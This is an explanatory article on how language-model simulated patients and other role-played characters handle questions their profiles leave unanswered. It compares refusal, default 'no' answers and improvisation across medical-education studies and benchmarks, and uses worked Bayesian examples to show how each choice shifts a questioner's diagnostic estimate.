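# Whether language models should refuse or improvise when asked about details absent from a simulated character's profile

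## What is a gap in a character's profile, and what can a model do with it?

A large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play a person. A designer gives the model a written description of that person, called the character's profile, as an instruction, and users then ask the character questions. In medicine the character is usually a patient, and medical teachers more often call the profile a script or a record. Medical schools have long paid actors, called standardized patients, to play the sick so that students can practice taking a history, which means asking about symptoms, past illnesses and habits before any examination. A language model that plays this role is called a simulated patient.

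A character's profile can't cover every question a user might ask. In *A Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT)–Powered Chatbot as a Simulated Patient*, Holderried, Stegemann–Philipps and colleagues (2024) at the University of Tübingen had 28 students interview a simulated patient played by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The patient, Ferdinand Wunderlich, was a 48-year-old who worked in a hospital's finance department and had nausea, chronic fatigue and ten kilograms of recent weight loss. One student typed, "Have you been on vacation recently?" The script contained nothing about travel, so the model made up a reply that Mr. Wunderlich had "not traveled recently" because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers classed this answer as fictitious. It sounds ordinary, but it bears on which infections a doctor would consider.

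Travel was a gap in Mr. Wunderlich's profile: a detail that someone asks about and that the profile neither states nor implies.

### How a profile becomes a character

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word is likely to follow the text so far, and the profile is part of that text. The Tübingen prompt addressed the model as Mr. Wunderlich, told it to answer questions and not to assist the user, and then set out the case as a list of topics with a possible answer to each. The software sent the whole conversation again with every new question, so earlier answers shaped later ones. The model still tended to break character, especially when the conversation turned to serious illness. Holderried and colleagues found that it helped most to add "Ferdinand Wunderlich:" at the end of each question the student typed, because the most likely text after a name and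 a colon is something that person would say.

A language model can produce an answer that isn't in the profile, whereas a database lookup returns nothing when an entry is missing. If a student asks about medication, the model will very probably repeat the drug names given in the profile. A fluent reply is also the likely continuation when the student asks about vacations, which the profile doesn't cover, because the model has learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people answer that question by talking about their vacations.

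Designers can counter this by instructing or training the model to admit ignorance, and newer models that reason before they reply can first compare the question with the profile. However, an instruction makes the model more likely to admit ignorance without guaranteeing that it will. *VeriSim* (2026) makes this argument against a rival simulator that relies on prompting. It suggests that a model told to act out memory loss might invent a timeline that contradicts the health record. The example is hypothetical, but the reasoning applies to any rule that exists only in a prompt.

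Some prompts also leave unclear how the model should handle gaps. The prompt in *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a system for teaching groups of medical students, tells the model "to become the person described in your script" and adds that the case facts define everything the patient knows about the condition. This limits the patient's medical knowledge but does not by itself specify how the model should reply when a student asks about something beyond it.

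### What can be missing

A profile has a gap only where it neither states nor implies an answer. Holderried and colleagues sorted their students' questions by how far the script covered them. "What medications are you taking and at what dosage?" had an explicit answer, since the script lists two blood pressure drugs with their doses. Other questions had implicit answers. The script says Mr. Wunderlich drinks four to five liters of water a day, so his weekly total can be calculated, and the researchers also classed his statement that he had not yet had any laboratory tests as based on implicit information. The script neither states nor implies an answer to the vacation question or to one about back pain from sitting at work, even though it gives him a desk job. Such questions made up roughly a quarter of the total.

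Gaps also differ in why the detail is missing, and this has more influence on what a sensible reply would be.

Many gaps are details that the character would certainly know but nobody wrote down. A man of 48, for example, knows whether he has been abroad this year and what he usually eats. After reading the transcripts, the Tübingen team added travel and diet to the script. They did not try to add everything. They judged that 141 of the 301 questions the script had covered only partly or not at all were irrelevant to this case, and they wanted to keep the script short to spare teachers work. A profile that anticipates every question is therefore unrealistic, even for a single patient with one illness.

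Other details lie beyond what the character could know. Patients arriving at an emergency department do not know their diagnosis or how their illness will progress, but a simulated patient's profile may contain these facts. Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PATIENTSIM*, built simulated emergency patients from real hospital records, with 24 items in each profile, including the diagnosis and whether the hospital admitted the patient. The designers included these two items so that the model could judge how ill to act, but instructed it not to reveal either one directly, "as the patient would not know this information". Such facts are not gaps in the strict sense, because the profile contains them, but the fitting reply is still that the patient does not know, as it would be for a gap. Characters from history and fiction have a similar knowledge boundary, often a date.

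The details a character can give also depend on who is speaking. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI doctors in online consultations, uses a speaker other than the patient, such as a parent or spouse, in 180 of its 579 public cases. A mother can report that her child has a fever but may not know what the child's stomach ache feels like.

Finally, some details require a measurement. A patient may know that a blood test took place, and may even remember the result, but cannot know by introspection a sodium level that nobody has measured. Kyung and colleagues point out that test results in hospital data are often sparse, and that no reliable method exists for generating artificial ones that fit the case. They therefore restricted their simulator to history taking, the part of a consultation that depends on what patients can report, and told the AI doctor in their experiments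 to avoid asking about laboratory results or scans.

### Refusal, default answer and improvisation

A model can respond to a gap in three ways. It can refuse, which here means replying without supplying any detail. Mr. Wunderlich might tell the student, "I'm not sure, I can't remember." It can give a default answer, a fixed reply the designer has chosen for every gap, such as "No" for a question about history and "The test was normal" for a question about a result. Or it can improvise by inventing a detail meant to fit the profile. Since the script gives Mr. Wunderlich two young sons, he might say, "We took the boys to the coast for a week in August."

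Improvised replies can also be plain. The one about the pandemic amounts to a "no", and a student who read only its first half could not have told it from a default answer. But a default "no" comes from a rule that ignores the case, so every patient in the system would give it. The model based the improvised "no" on its estimate of what such a man would say at such a time, and added a reason that nobody had asked for. Another run of the same model might have invented a trip to Spain instead.

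Refusals vary too. "I don't know", spoken in character, keeps the interview going and gives the questioner some information about the person: this man does not remember, or never noticed. Stepping out of the role gives information about the software. When one Tübingen student asked what a physical examination would show, the model apologized, described itself as "a language AI" without access to visual information, and recommended seeing a doctor. Both replies leave the gap unfilled, so both count as refusals, but only the second ends the pretense. (Models can drop the role without refusing anything. On being greeted, Mr. Wunderlich sometimes asked the doctor, "How can I help you?")

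An in-character "I don't know" is also ambiguous, because a doctor cannot tell whether the character is forgetful or the profile is incomplete. Kyung and colleagues give some of their simulated patients a poor memory, with instructions to forget diagnoses, operations and current medicines, so these patients will answer "I don't remember" to questions that the profile covers in full. Zhu and colleagues remove part of this ambiguity for questionnaires and self-examinations. Their software returns separate results for missing evidence, an answer the patient does not know, a task the patient cannot do and one the patient declines.

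### What silence in a profile means

The choice between "no" and "I don't know" depends on how to treat information missing from a record, an older question in logic and database design. Under the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalized, anything the record does not list is false. For example, if a train timetable shows no train at noon, there isn't one. Under the open-world assumption, anything the record does not list is unknown.

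An allergy list shows why the difference matters. Mr. Wunderlich's script lists one allergy, to penicillin. If a student asks whether he reacts to latex, the answer is no on a closed-world reading, because latex is not on the list, and unknown on an open-world reading. An empty list is even harder to interpret, since it could mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. Hospital software has to distinguish the two. HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide*, part of a widely used family of standards for exchanging health data, has one code for no known allergies and another for no available information about allergies. In the record system that Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints* documents, "no known allergies" has its own code, while an empty response means that nobody asked. A program that read the empty response as "no known allergies" could clear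 a patient for a drug when nobody had asked about allergies.

Profiles for simulated characters rarely have such codes, though some have a partial version. Kyung and colleagues' profiles have one field for symptoms the patient has and another for symptoms the patient has explicitly denied. The model can truthfully answer "no" when asked about a symptom in the second field, but a symptom in neither field is still a gap.

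The two assumptions also make it harder to tell whether an answer is implied or missing. Holderried and colleagues give "Do you have a history of thyroid disease?" as an example of a question that the script covers indirectly or in part. The shortened script they print lists several past illnesses, but not thyroid disease. A rater who takes the list as complete can infer the answer "no", while one who takes it as a selection would see a gap. Two careful raters could therefore disagree without either having misread the script.

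A model that answers "no" by default is making the closed-world assumption, which treats anything absent from the profile as false. Refusing to answer fits the open-world assumption, which treats absent details as unknown. Improvising also starts from the open-world assumption, but the model then invents an answer. That answer becomes a fact about the character that exists only in the transcript, and the model has to stay consistent with it from then on.

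Zhu and colleagues write the open-world assumption into their prompt. The model must not treat "not recorded" as absent, normal or negative. If a doctor lists danger signs, the model must check each one separately and may not answer "none of those" merely because the record doesn't mention them. If a real person in the speaker's position might not know the answer, the model should reply that they don't know. It may invent a detail only when not knowing would be clearly unreasonable, and it must invent as little as possible. The prompt's example is a patient who is asked "Is it still itchy now?" while describing an itch. The model may never invent test results.

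### What different uses need from an answer

Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on what the character is for. Most published studies of simulated patients in medical education concern training. *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies, and the 23 that tested simulated patients in practice all dealt with skills such as history taking, communication and clinical reasoning. Students need a patient who sounds realistic and can respond when a question goes beyond the script, but whose answers do not teach bad medicine. How to balance these needs is still largely a matter of judgment, because only five of the 23 studies measured learning objectively.

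Researchers in this area often call invented details "hallucination". In *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*, Li and Lutfi (2026) define hallucination as factually incorrect or contextually irrelevant content, and warn that it may compromise the accuracy of the history. This definition fits a patient who denies a symptom that is in the script, but it fits Mr. Wunderlich's missed vacation poorly, because there was no fact for the reply to get wrong and the reply was relevant to the question.

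Developers also use simulated patients to test doctor models, which are language models that question the patient and propose diagnoses. Zhu and colleagues tested doctor models from 12 families on the same simulator and scored their care plans against physician-reviewed references. If the patient invents a fever for one doctor model and not for another, the two have seen different patients, and the reference may be right for only one of them. Testers therefore want answers that are stable and traceable to the record. Two senior physicians audited 32 simulated consultations turn by turn for *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark built on real general-practice encounters. They were told to fail a turn only if it contained unsupported or contradictory content. Read literally, that standard would fail even the harmless remark about the pandemic. But Kyung and colleagues object that a patient who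 only repeats the record limits the doctor to questions that whoever wrote the record foresaw.

Social scientists have begun to use models in place of survey respondents. The profile may then give only an age, a region, an occupation and a political party, so the model has to improvise nearly every answer. The researcher needs the answers, taken together, to match those that people of that description would have given, including the share who would have ticked "don't know". It matters little whether any one invented voter resembles an actual voter. Because a refusal counts as a response, a model that refuses too often or too seldom distorts the result.

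In games, interactive fiction and companion apps, users mostly want the scene to continue. If an innkeeper's profile doesn't name his daughter, having him say he doesn't know her name spoils the scene. The model can invent a name without harm, as long as it keeps using the same one.

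## Why are many simulated patients told to refuse, and how is it done?

Medical teachers had to deal with unscripted questions long before language models existed. Students can ask a standardized patient anything, and the actor has to answer at once and in character. Published teaching cases give actors guidance on behavior as well as facts. For TeleMedBench, Zhu and colleagues took 262 cases from MedEdPORTAL, a journal of medical teaching materials. They used the instructions for actors to derive 2,297 items, almost nine per case, for the patient to raise or respond to, such as worries, disclosures and reactions to a proposed treatment. Even a script this detailed can't cover every question, and when it doesn't, the actor has to rely on common sense and whatever the trainer has said about handling gaps.

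Most early virtual characters selected each reply from lines that designers had written in advance. A question outside the script got a prepared evasion or an unsuitable line, but the character could not invent new details about itself. A language model writes its own replies and can invent such details, so many designers now try to regain control by telling it to refuse questions that the profile doesn't answer.

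### What refusal protects

The case for refusal is strongest when the simulated patient is used to test doctor models, because an invented detail can give one model a clue that another lacks. A patient that always answers "I don't know" when asked about missing details avoids this problem. In *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*, Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024) cite fairness to the doctor models as one reason to test the patient too.

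Refusal makes a transcript easier to check. When every statement has to come from the patient's record, a program can search for the matching entry. An invented detail has no entry, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether it suits the case. Even with refusal, consultations still differ because doctor models ask different questions.

Designers also want to keep falsehoods out of the patient's history. In *MEDIQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the doctor model asks about recent changes to the patient's medication, "especially anything related to your diabetes". The patient replies that it started taking insulin last week, but according to the record it takes no medication. The record contained the answer in this case, and the model may have followed the lead in the question instead. A model allowed to invent details could do the same where the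 record has no answer. Li and colleagues warn that false information about medication can lead to the wrong treatment.

Refusal also helps keep comparisons fair when a doctor model is being trained. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains one by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score. It runs nine consultations on the same case, with the same starting information and number of questions allowed, and scores each one partly by comparing it with the other eight. If the patient invented a different history each time, the doctor model would sometimes reach the right diagnosis because it had been given an easier patient, and training would reinforce whatever it had done in that consultation.

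### Three ways to build a patient from a record

In MediQ, Li and colleagues compared several ways of making a simulated patient keep to its record. MediQ turns multiple-choice exam questions, each of which came with a paragraph about a patient, into consultations. The doctor model sees only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and has to ask for the rest before it chooses an answer. They used GPT-3.5 as the patient. Newer models have long surpassed it, so the scores are out of date, but later simulators still use similar methods.

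One of their examples is a 40-year-old woman who sleeps badly, has lost her appetite and feels hopeless. The doctor model asks, "What time do you usually go to bed at night?" Her record states only that she goes to bed early.

In the version called Direct, the model receives the record, the question, and an instruction to answer from the given context. The prompt includes no instruction for handling details missing from the record.

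Instruct adds rules requiring the model to be truthful, use only the record and draw no inferences. If the record has no answer, the model must reply, "The patient cannot answer this question, please do not ask this question again."

In Fact-Select, a model first breaks the record into a numbered list of atomic facts, the smallest statements that make sense on their own. The woman's record yields ten, including "Patient is not on any medications." For every question, the patient model then picks at most two facts that answer it, or gives the same refusal as in Instruct. Because the model copies sentences instead of composing them, it has much less opportunity to invent details.

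In the printed examples, all three versions answer that she goes to bed early rather than refusing, even though the doctor model asked for a time and the record contains none. The answer is sensible, but a stricter reading of the same prompt would have led to a refusal, so a rule about gaps still depends on what the model treats as a gap.

Li and colleagues scored the three versions in two ways. For factuality, they split each reply into statements that each make a single claim, calculated the share that the record supports, and averaged those shares. To check a statement against the record, they converted sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and counted a pair as a match if its similarity was at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. For patients that speak in the first person, GPT-4 judged whether the record supported each statement instead. The questions came from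 consultations that various doctor models had held over 1,272 cases.

To measure relevance, they turned each fact in a record into a question and scored how closely the patient's reply resembled that fact. They also showed human annotators pairs of replies to 500 questions and asked which was more accurate and complete. The win rate below is the share of comparisons that each version won, excluding ties.

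| Patient version | Factuality | Relevance | Win rate with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.9% | 75.5% | 36.1% |
| Instruct | 62.8% | 78.6% | 37.4% |
| Fact-Select | 89.1% | 79.9% | 63.8% |

Telling the model to refuse raised factuality by about seven points, and making it choose from a list raised it by another 26. An instruction alone was therefore a weak safeguard, at least for GPT-3.5, and limiting the model's possible responses worked far better.

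However, the score gap between the versions overstates how much they invented. Direct often answered with a bare "Yes", which can be true without matching any sentence in the record. Li and colleagues partly attribute its low score to this habit, and they told the annotators to mark such answers down too. Instruct lost points partly for drawing inferences. In one case, the doctor model asked about unusual bruising and the patient replied that it was important to ask the patient about unusual bruising, which is confused but adds no false symptom.

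Neither score measures how often the patient refused when it should have. Every question in the relevance test has an answer in the record, so the test doesn't cover what the patient does when the answer is missing. The factuality formula has no separate rule for refusals. Taken literally, it counts "The patient cannot answer this question" as unsupported, because nothing in the record matches that sentence. This may partly explain why a patient that copies its answers from the record scored 89.1% rather than close to 100%.

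The refusal is out of character, since no patient talks like that. Li and colleagues also wrote a version that puts the chosen facts in the first person and refuses with "I cannot answer this question", but they used the third-person version for their experiments on doctor models. The request not to ask again was meant to save the doctor model's time, but doctor models still repeated many questions, especially those whose answers were not in the record.

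### When "no" counts as honest

Liao and colleagues control the simulated patient by sorting the doctor's messages before the patient replies. Their State Aware Patient Simulator is modelled on the structure of task-oriented dialogue systems, which is software for jobs such as booking a table. One component, the state tracker, is a language model that classifies each message in up to three steps. It first classifies the message as a question, advice or something else. It then labels questions and advice as specific or vague, and searches the record for answers to the specific ones. If the record has no answer to a specific question, the tracker classifies the question as an ineffective inquiry.

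The classification determines what information the reply-writing model receives. If the record covers the question, the model receives the relevant passage and an instruction to answer from it. If the inquiry is ineffective, it receives only the conversation so far and an instruction to deny. Without new information from the record, it cannot reveal facts that the doctor model has not asked for, but it also cannot detect the tracker's mistakes. If the tracker overlooks a fever in the record, the patient will deny having one. Liao and colleagues found the tracker slightly less accurate than human participants at classifying messages.

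In early trials, doctor models could extract a lot by repeatedly asking vague questions like "Where do you feel uncomfortable?" The simulated patient therefore responds to such questions by asking for more specific ones, even when the record contains plenty of relevant information.

Liao and colleagues use a measure called Honest to test whether a simulated patient makes things up. They pool the replies to ineffective inquiries and to advice whose results the record lacks, then calculate the share that contain at least one word from a preset list of negative words. The test set had 4,000 questions based on 50 hospital cases. GPT-4 drafted the conversations and human reviewers corrected them.

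This measure is easy to apply and consistent, but it checks the form of a reply and not its content. "No, I gave up drinking after my divorce" would presumably pass because it contains a negative word, even though the divorce is invented. "You'd have to ask my wife" might fail, although it invents almost nothing. The treatment of advice is also inconsistent. Under the simulator's table of required behaviors, the patient should follow advice when the record has no result for it, but the measure requires a negative word. A patient who replies "All right, I'll book the scan" follows the table but could still count as dishonest.

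A bigger problem is that Honest treats denial and uncertainty as equivalent. Its written rule for ineffective inquiries lets the patient express either, and the table shortens this to "Negation". But "I don't know whether it has grown" is a refusal, while "No, it hasn't grown" is a default answer if the patient must say no whenever the profile lacks a detail.

Liao and colleagues give an example consultation with a patient who has had a lump on the ear for over a year. The lump has ulcerated and bled repeatedly for three months and will not heal. When the doctor model asks whether it has tended to grow or harden, the tracker marks the question as an ineffective inquiry, and the patient replies that there has been no noticeable change in size or hardness. The tracker gives the same label to questions about water in the ear, frequent cleaning, injury, earlier ear disease and a family history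 of inherited ear disease, and the patient denies all of these.

The Honest measure counts these replies as good because it allows a closed-world reading of the record, in which anything the record omits is taken to be false. MediQ's factuality score would count them as unsupported because no statement in the record matches them.

"No" can be a reasonable answer because most people do not have most symptoms, and doctors are more likely to write down a problem than its absence. If a man with a sprained ankle has a record that does not mention double vision, he probably doesn't have it. This reasoning is much weaker for the ear patient, because whether a bleeding lump is growing is part of the complaint itself, and a good doctor would want to know. A missing entry may only mean that nobody wrote the answer down.

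The doctor model also cannot distinguish symptoms recorded as absent from symptoms missing from the record, because the patient answers "no" to both. Liao and colleagues count a recorded denial, such as "no tenderness", as information, so the patient passes it on truthfully, but a "no" about an unrecorded symptom means only that the record doesn't mention it.

This rule affected a large part of each consultation. When GPT-4 played the doctor on 50 hospital cases in Liao and colleagues' study, 91% of its questions were specific but only 23% had an answer in the record. About 68% were therefore ineffective inquiries, meaning specific questions that the record did not answer. Across the seven doctor models, this share ranged from 34% to 70%. In the Tübingen study of Mr. Wunderlich, only about a quarter of the students' questions went beyond the script. The two studies differed in both their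 questioners and their profiles. Teachers wrote the Tübingen script for an interview, whereas Liao and colleagues used hospital cases.

Because gaps are so common, how they are scored also matters for the doctor models. Liao and colleagues measure how well a doctor model asks questions by the share of its questions that have recorded answers, so a sensible question lowers the model's score if the hospital's notes don't cover the topic.

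### How newer simulators enforce refusal

Many designers in 2026 still limit simulated patients mostly to what is in the record, but some no longer rely on the prompt alone to do this. Zhu and colleagues, whose prompt treats most missing information as unknown, apply a stricter policy when they build a case. The policy allows them to fill in a missing age or decide whether the speaker is the patient's mother, as long as they mark such details as synthetic. They may not add medical history, symptoms or examination findings that the source does not support.

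For some kinds of evidence, the software limits what the patient model can invent. The model receives the names and dates of the patient's scans and photographs but not their contents, so it can share a scan but has no description to embellish. If the doctor model requests a self-examination, such as looking at a rash, the patient model searches the case for a matching finding and submits a reference to it. The software checks that the reference is valid and returns the recorded finding word for word. If there is no matching finding, it reports that the evidence is unavailable.

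This resembles Fact-Select in that the model chooses an entry and the software supplies the wording. It works well for self-examinations because they involve a limited set of observations. Ordinary conversation is harder to restrict without making the patient sound like a database. In conversation, the patient still writes its own replies under the rules in the prompt.

The doctor model can also consult a short form that the patient filled in before the visit. The form may be incomplete, and Zhu and colleagues specify that an omitted field does not imply a negative finding, so the open-world reading applies to the documents as well as to the patient.

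Zhan and colleagues start from published reports of rare diseases. A language model divides each report into atomic facts and separates those the patient could describe from those a clinician would have to discover. The simulated patient may disclose only the first group. The doctor model can ask up to ten questions before it must move on to examinations and tests.

In one of their printed consultations, for example, a 27-year-old man has had a growing lump in his scrotum for three months. He tells the doctor model that he has had no fever, night sweats or unexplained weight loss, that he has never had cancer, and that he does not know of any in his family. In a single final question, the doctor model asks about sexually transmitted infections, an undescended testicle, a hernia, smoking and alcohol. The man does not remember being told of any infection, does not know about the testicle or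 the hernia, and says he is "not sure about my current smoking or alcohol use".

Here the patient does not turn missing facts into denials, and the answers are easy to trace, but some are less believable than others. A man might well not know that he had an undescended testicle as a baby, and he could have had an infection without a diagnosis. But he knows whether he smokes. That information is missing from the record, and the simulator has presented it as something the man doesn't know. The rules of Zhu and colleagues might let the patient invent an answer about smoking, since it would be strange not to know.

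The software adds a note for the doctor model that lists the five topics the patient could not answer questions about and marks the list as final. The note serves the same purpose as "please do not ask this question again" in MediQ, but it is separate from the patient's speech. The patient can therefore stay in character while the doctor model is still informed that asking again would be pointless. The note came too late to help in this case because the doctor model had no questions left.

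The software handles examinations without a simulated character. When the doctor model asks for vital signs or blood tests, the software returns "Not available in record". This is unrealistic, since a nurse in a real clinic would take the man's pulse, but nobody could mistake the reply for a normal pulse or for a forgetful patient. The doctor model still had biopsy results, which led it to consider sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the most likely diagnosis.

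### How the same reply scores under different rules

Designers who tell a simulated patient to keep to the record need to check whether it does. The four measures below would give different results for the same reply. For example, a doctor model might ask, "Does anyone in your family have asthma?" when the record doesn't mention the family.

| Measure | "I don't know." | "No." | "Yes, my sister has it." |
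|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality in Li and colleagues | No separate rule; unsupported if taken literally | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Honest in Liao and colleagues | Passes if its wording is on the list | Passes | Fails |
| Factual accuracy in Zhu and colleagues | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Physicians' audit in *GPAgentBench-2K* | Passes | Fails if read literally | Fails |

Factuality and the physicians' audit both count any addition as an error, even one that is plausible and irrelevant to the diagnosis. This is defensible in a test because the auditor doesn't have to guess which additions will matter.

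Zhu and colleagues use a far more lenient measure, which checks whether the patient's statements contradict the record and ignores details that the record does not mention. Three language models each judged the conversations and found the patient accurate in 97.9% to 99.5% of the replies that could be compared with the record. The highest figure came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had also played the patient. These results suggest that the patient rarely contradicts its record. They do not show how often it obeyed the instruction to leave missing information unknown, because inventing a detail absent from the record, such as a sister with asthma, would not lower the score.

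## How do "I don't know", "no" and an invented answer change the questioner's conclusion?

Doctors ask questions to revise their estimate of what is wrong, and Bayes' rule shows how much each answer should change that estimate. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain complaint have a particular disease. One symptom has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning 80% of patients with the disease have it, and a specificity of 70%, meaning 70% of patients without the disease do not. Assume also that patients report the symptom accurately.

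Of 1,000 such patients, 300 have the disease, and 240 of those will say "yes" when a doctor asks about the symptom. So will 210 of the 700 who don't have the disease. A "yes" therefore comes from one of 450 people, 240 of whom are ill, and the probability of disease rises from 30% to 53.3%. Of the 550 people who say "no", only 60 have the disease, so the probability falls to 10.9%. The general formula is:

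P(disease | answer) = P(answer | disease) × P(disease) ÷ P(answer)

If patients with and without the disease are equally likely to say "I don't know", then P(answer | disease) equals P(answer), so the probability of disease stays at 30%.

Some diagnostic software does this arithmetic explicitly. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor system in which a language model handles the conversation while a separate program keeps a probability for every disease. The program gives hedged answers less weight, so if a patient says "I think so", it counts the "yes" at half strength. In this example, that would raise the probability to only 37.2%.

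### A patient who has the disease

Suppose a simulated patient has the disease, but the profile doesn't mention the symptom. Real patients with the disease would say "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, so the doctor's estimate would average 0.8 × 53.3% + 0.2 × 10.9% = 44.8%. A refusal leaves the estimate at 30%, and a default "no" always lowers it to 10.9%.

A simulator that is given the diagnosis and always picks the most likely answer will say "yes" every time. This raises the questioner's estimate to 53.3% and makes the case too easy. "Yes" is the most plausible answer for each patient, so the distortion appears only across many patients, because all of them report the symptom when a fifth should lack it.

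The differences grow as the interview goes on. The table extends the example to three symptoms with the same sensitivity and specificity, assuming the symptoms are independent once we know whether the patient has the disease.

| How the simulated patient fills gaps | Estimate after one question | Estimate after three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always "I don't know" | 30% | 30% |
| Always "no" | 10.9% | 1.0% |
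| Always the likeliest answer, knowing the diagnosis | 53.3% | 89.0% |
| As real patients would answer (average) | 44.8% | 64.3% |

Three gaps in one interview is a small number, since most of GPT-4's questions in the study by Liao and colleagues had no answer in the record.

The most likely answer also depends on what information the simulator has. Only 45% of all the patients in the example have the symptom, so without the diagnosis, "no" is more likely, and the simulator would behave exactly like one that answers "no" by default.

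An answer can reduce a questioner's uncertainty while leading them away from the truth. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that question patients in order to send them to the right hospital department. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all the options are equally likely, and defines the information gain of an exchange as the fall in entropy. In the example, "I don't know" gains zero bits because it leaves the doctor's estimate unchanged, and "no" gains 0.38. "Yes" gains −0.12, because 53.3% is closer to 50% than 30% is. When the patient has the disease, the default "no" is therefore the most informative of the three replies by this measure, yet it leads the doctor furthest from the truth. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice, with GPT-3.5's entropy falling sharply during the dialogues while its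 accuracy in the later turns stayed weak.

### How refusal narrows an interview

Even if "I don't know" leaves the estimate unchanged, it limits the lines of reasoning a doctor can explore, which is why Kyung and colleagues object to refusal. A doctor might suspect a blood clot in the lung and ask about long flights, swollen legs and recent surgery. If the profile covers none of these, three refusals in a row stall the interview, and the doctor has to drop the diagnosis or keep it without evidence. A second doctor who happens to ask about topics in the profile has a normal conversation.

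Kyung and colleagues make the same objection to default answers, and add that assuming normal test results can mislead physicians. Their own simulator improvises in conversation and leaves out tests. They reason that what patients say about themselves is uncertain anyway, so it can vary in a way that blood test results can't. They compared eight language models in the role of the patient, but did not test their argument by running a refusing version of the simulator to see whether doctors explored less.

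*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test in which a physician or a language model has to request each piece of information. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and answers the requests. In early trials, a significant fraction of requests concerned details that the published case didn't contain, and the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available". Nori and colleagues saw that this reply discouraged valid alternative ways of reasoning and revealed which requests were off the expected path. They then had the Gatekeeper invent findings that fit the case, without labelling them as invented. They give no figures for how the change affected diagnoses, so the evidence is their observation from trying both policies, not a measured comparison.

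### When "I don't know" is evidence

The "off-path" problem shows that refusals are often not neutral. The people who write up a case know the diagnosis, and they tend to include the findings that led to it. Suppose that write-ups mention the symptom in the example for 90% of patients with the disease and 40% of patients without it. A simulator that refuses whenever the write-up doesn't mention the symptom will then say "I don't know" for 30 of the 300 patients with the disease and 420 of the 700 without. A doctor model that had learned this pattern could lower its estimate of the chance of disease to 6.7%, further than an honest "no" would justify. These percentages are invented, but any difference between the two groups would make a refusal informative.

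Some designers tell the doctor model to react to refusals. In *MedAction* (2026), which covers diagnosis over several rounds of testing, the prompt lists unavailable tests and tells the model to treat them "as a reason to PIVOT your diagnostic direction". This is reasonable practical advice, since a doctor who can't get one test should look for another. But a missing biopsy isn't evidence against cancer, so a model that ranks cancer lower because nobody recorded a biopsy is wrongly treating a refusal as a negative result.

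"I don't know" can also mislead in the opposite direction, when the question is about something people can't help knowing. Many people couldn't say what their grandfather died of, but anyone who is awake and thinking clearly knows whether their head hurts. If a patient in an emergency department can't say whether they have a headache, a good doctor will wonder about confusion, drugs or a stroke. Suppose that 10% of patients with the disease are too confused to answer, compared with 1% of the others. Then 30 of the 300 patients with the disease and 7 of the 700 without it say "I don't know", so the reply raises the probability of disease from 30% to 81%. If a simulated patient gives that reply only because its profile doesn't mention headaches, the increase is unwarranted.

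"I don't know" can therefore justify an estimate of 7%, 30% or 81%, depending on why the patient said it. Zhu and colleagues' TeleMedBench avoids part of this problem by making an exception for details a patient would almost certainly know. The doctor can also ask again. Kesmen and colleagues' software repeats a question with a clarification when it can't extract an answer, which may help if a real patient misunderstood. If the detail is missing from a simulated patient's profile, repeating the question uses up a turn and usually produces the same reply.

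### Default answers and false reassurance

The danger of default answers is clearest with test results. *AI Hospital* (2024) uses separate language models to play the patient, the doctor and an examiner who returns test results. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turns medical exam questions into consultations in which the doctor model has to gather its own information, including from tests. According to Kyung and colleagues, both simulators default to a normal result when a case does not define the test.

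Answering "normal" keeps the consultation moving, and for a routine test unrelated to the complaint it will usually be right. However, doctors mostly order tests because they suspect something, and the better the test, the more harm a false "normal" does. If the symptom in the example is replaced with a test that has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only 15 of the 300 patients with the disease would have a normal result, compared with 630 of the 700 without it. A normal result therefore lowers the probability of disease from 30% to 2.3%, and a doctor who trusts it should stop considering the disease. If the patient has the disease and the case author merely left the test out, the simulator's answer has misled a doctor who asked the right question.

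Human reviewers scored AI Hospital's examiner above 95 out of 100 for accuracy on dialogues generated from 50 medical records. They assessed whether it understood the request and returned the corresponding result. The score does not measure how often a result assumed to be normal would have been abnormal in the real patient.

The patient simulator in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) mixes the two policies, returning a fixed sentence when the record has no answer. For a test, the sentence is "This test was not performed yet", which is accurate and doesn't suggest a normal result. For a symptom, it is "The patient denies this symptom", even when the record doesn't mention the symptom. The paper presents these sentences as a guard against invention that prevents false positives. They do keep the model from inventing symptoms, but the second sentence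 makes it invent denials.

A refusal can also turn into a default "no" after the patient has spoken. The software in MoBayes converts each reply into a value such as "yes", "no" or "unknown". Its instructions favor "unknown" when a reply is vague, but Kesmen and colleagues acknowledge that it can record an uncertain reply as "no". Their error count excludes these cases.

### Does knowing the diagnosis tilt what a model invents?

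The case in the example was too easy because the simulator knew the diagnosis. Kyung and colleagues' profiles also include the diagnosis, which probably biases invented details toward the disease. For example, a simulated patient with pneumonia might invent chills because they are a textbook symptom. Kyung and colleagues didn't test for this bias.

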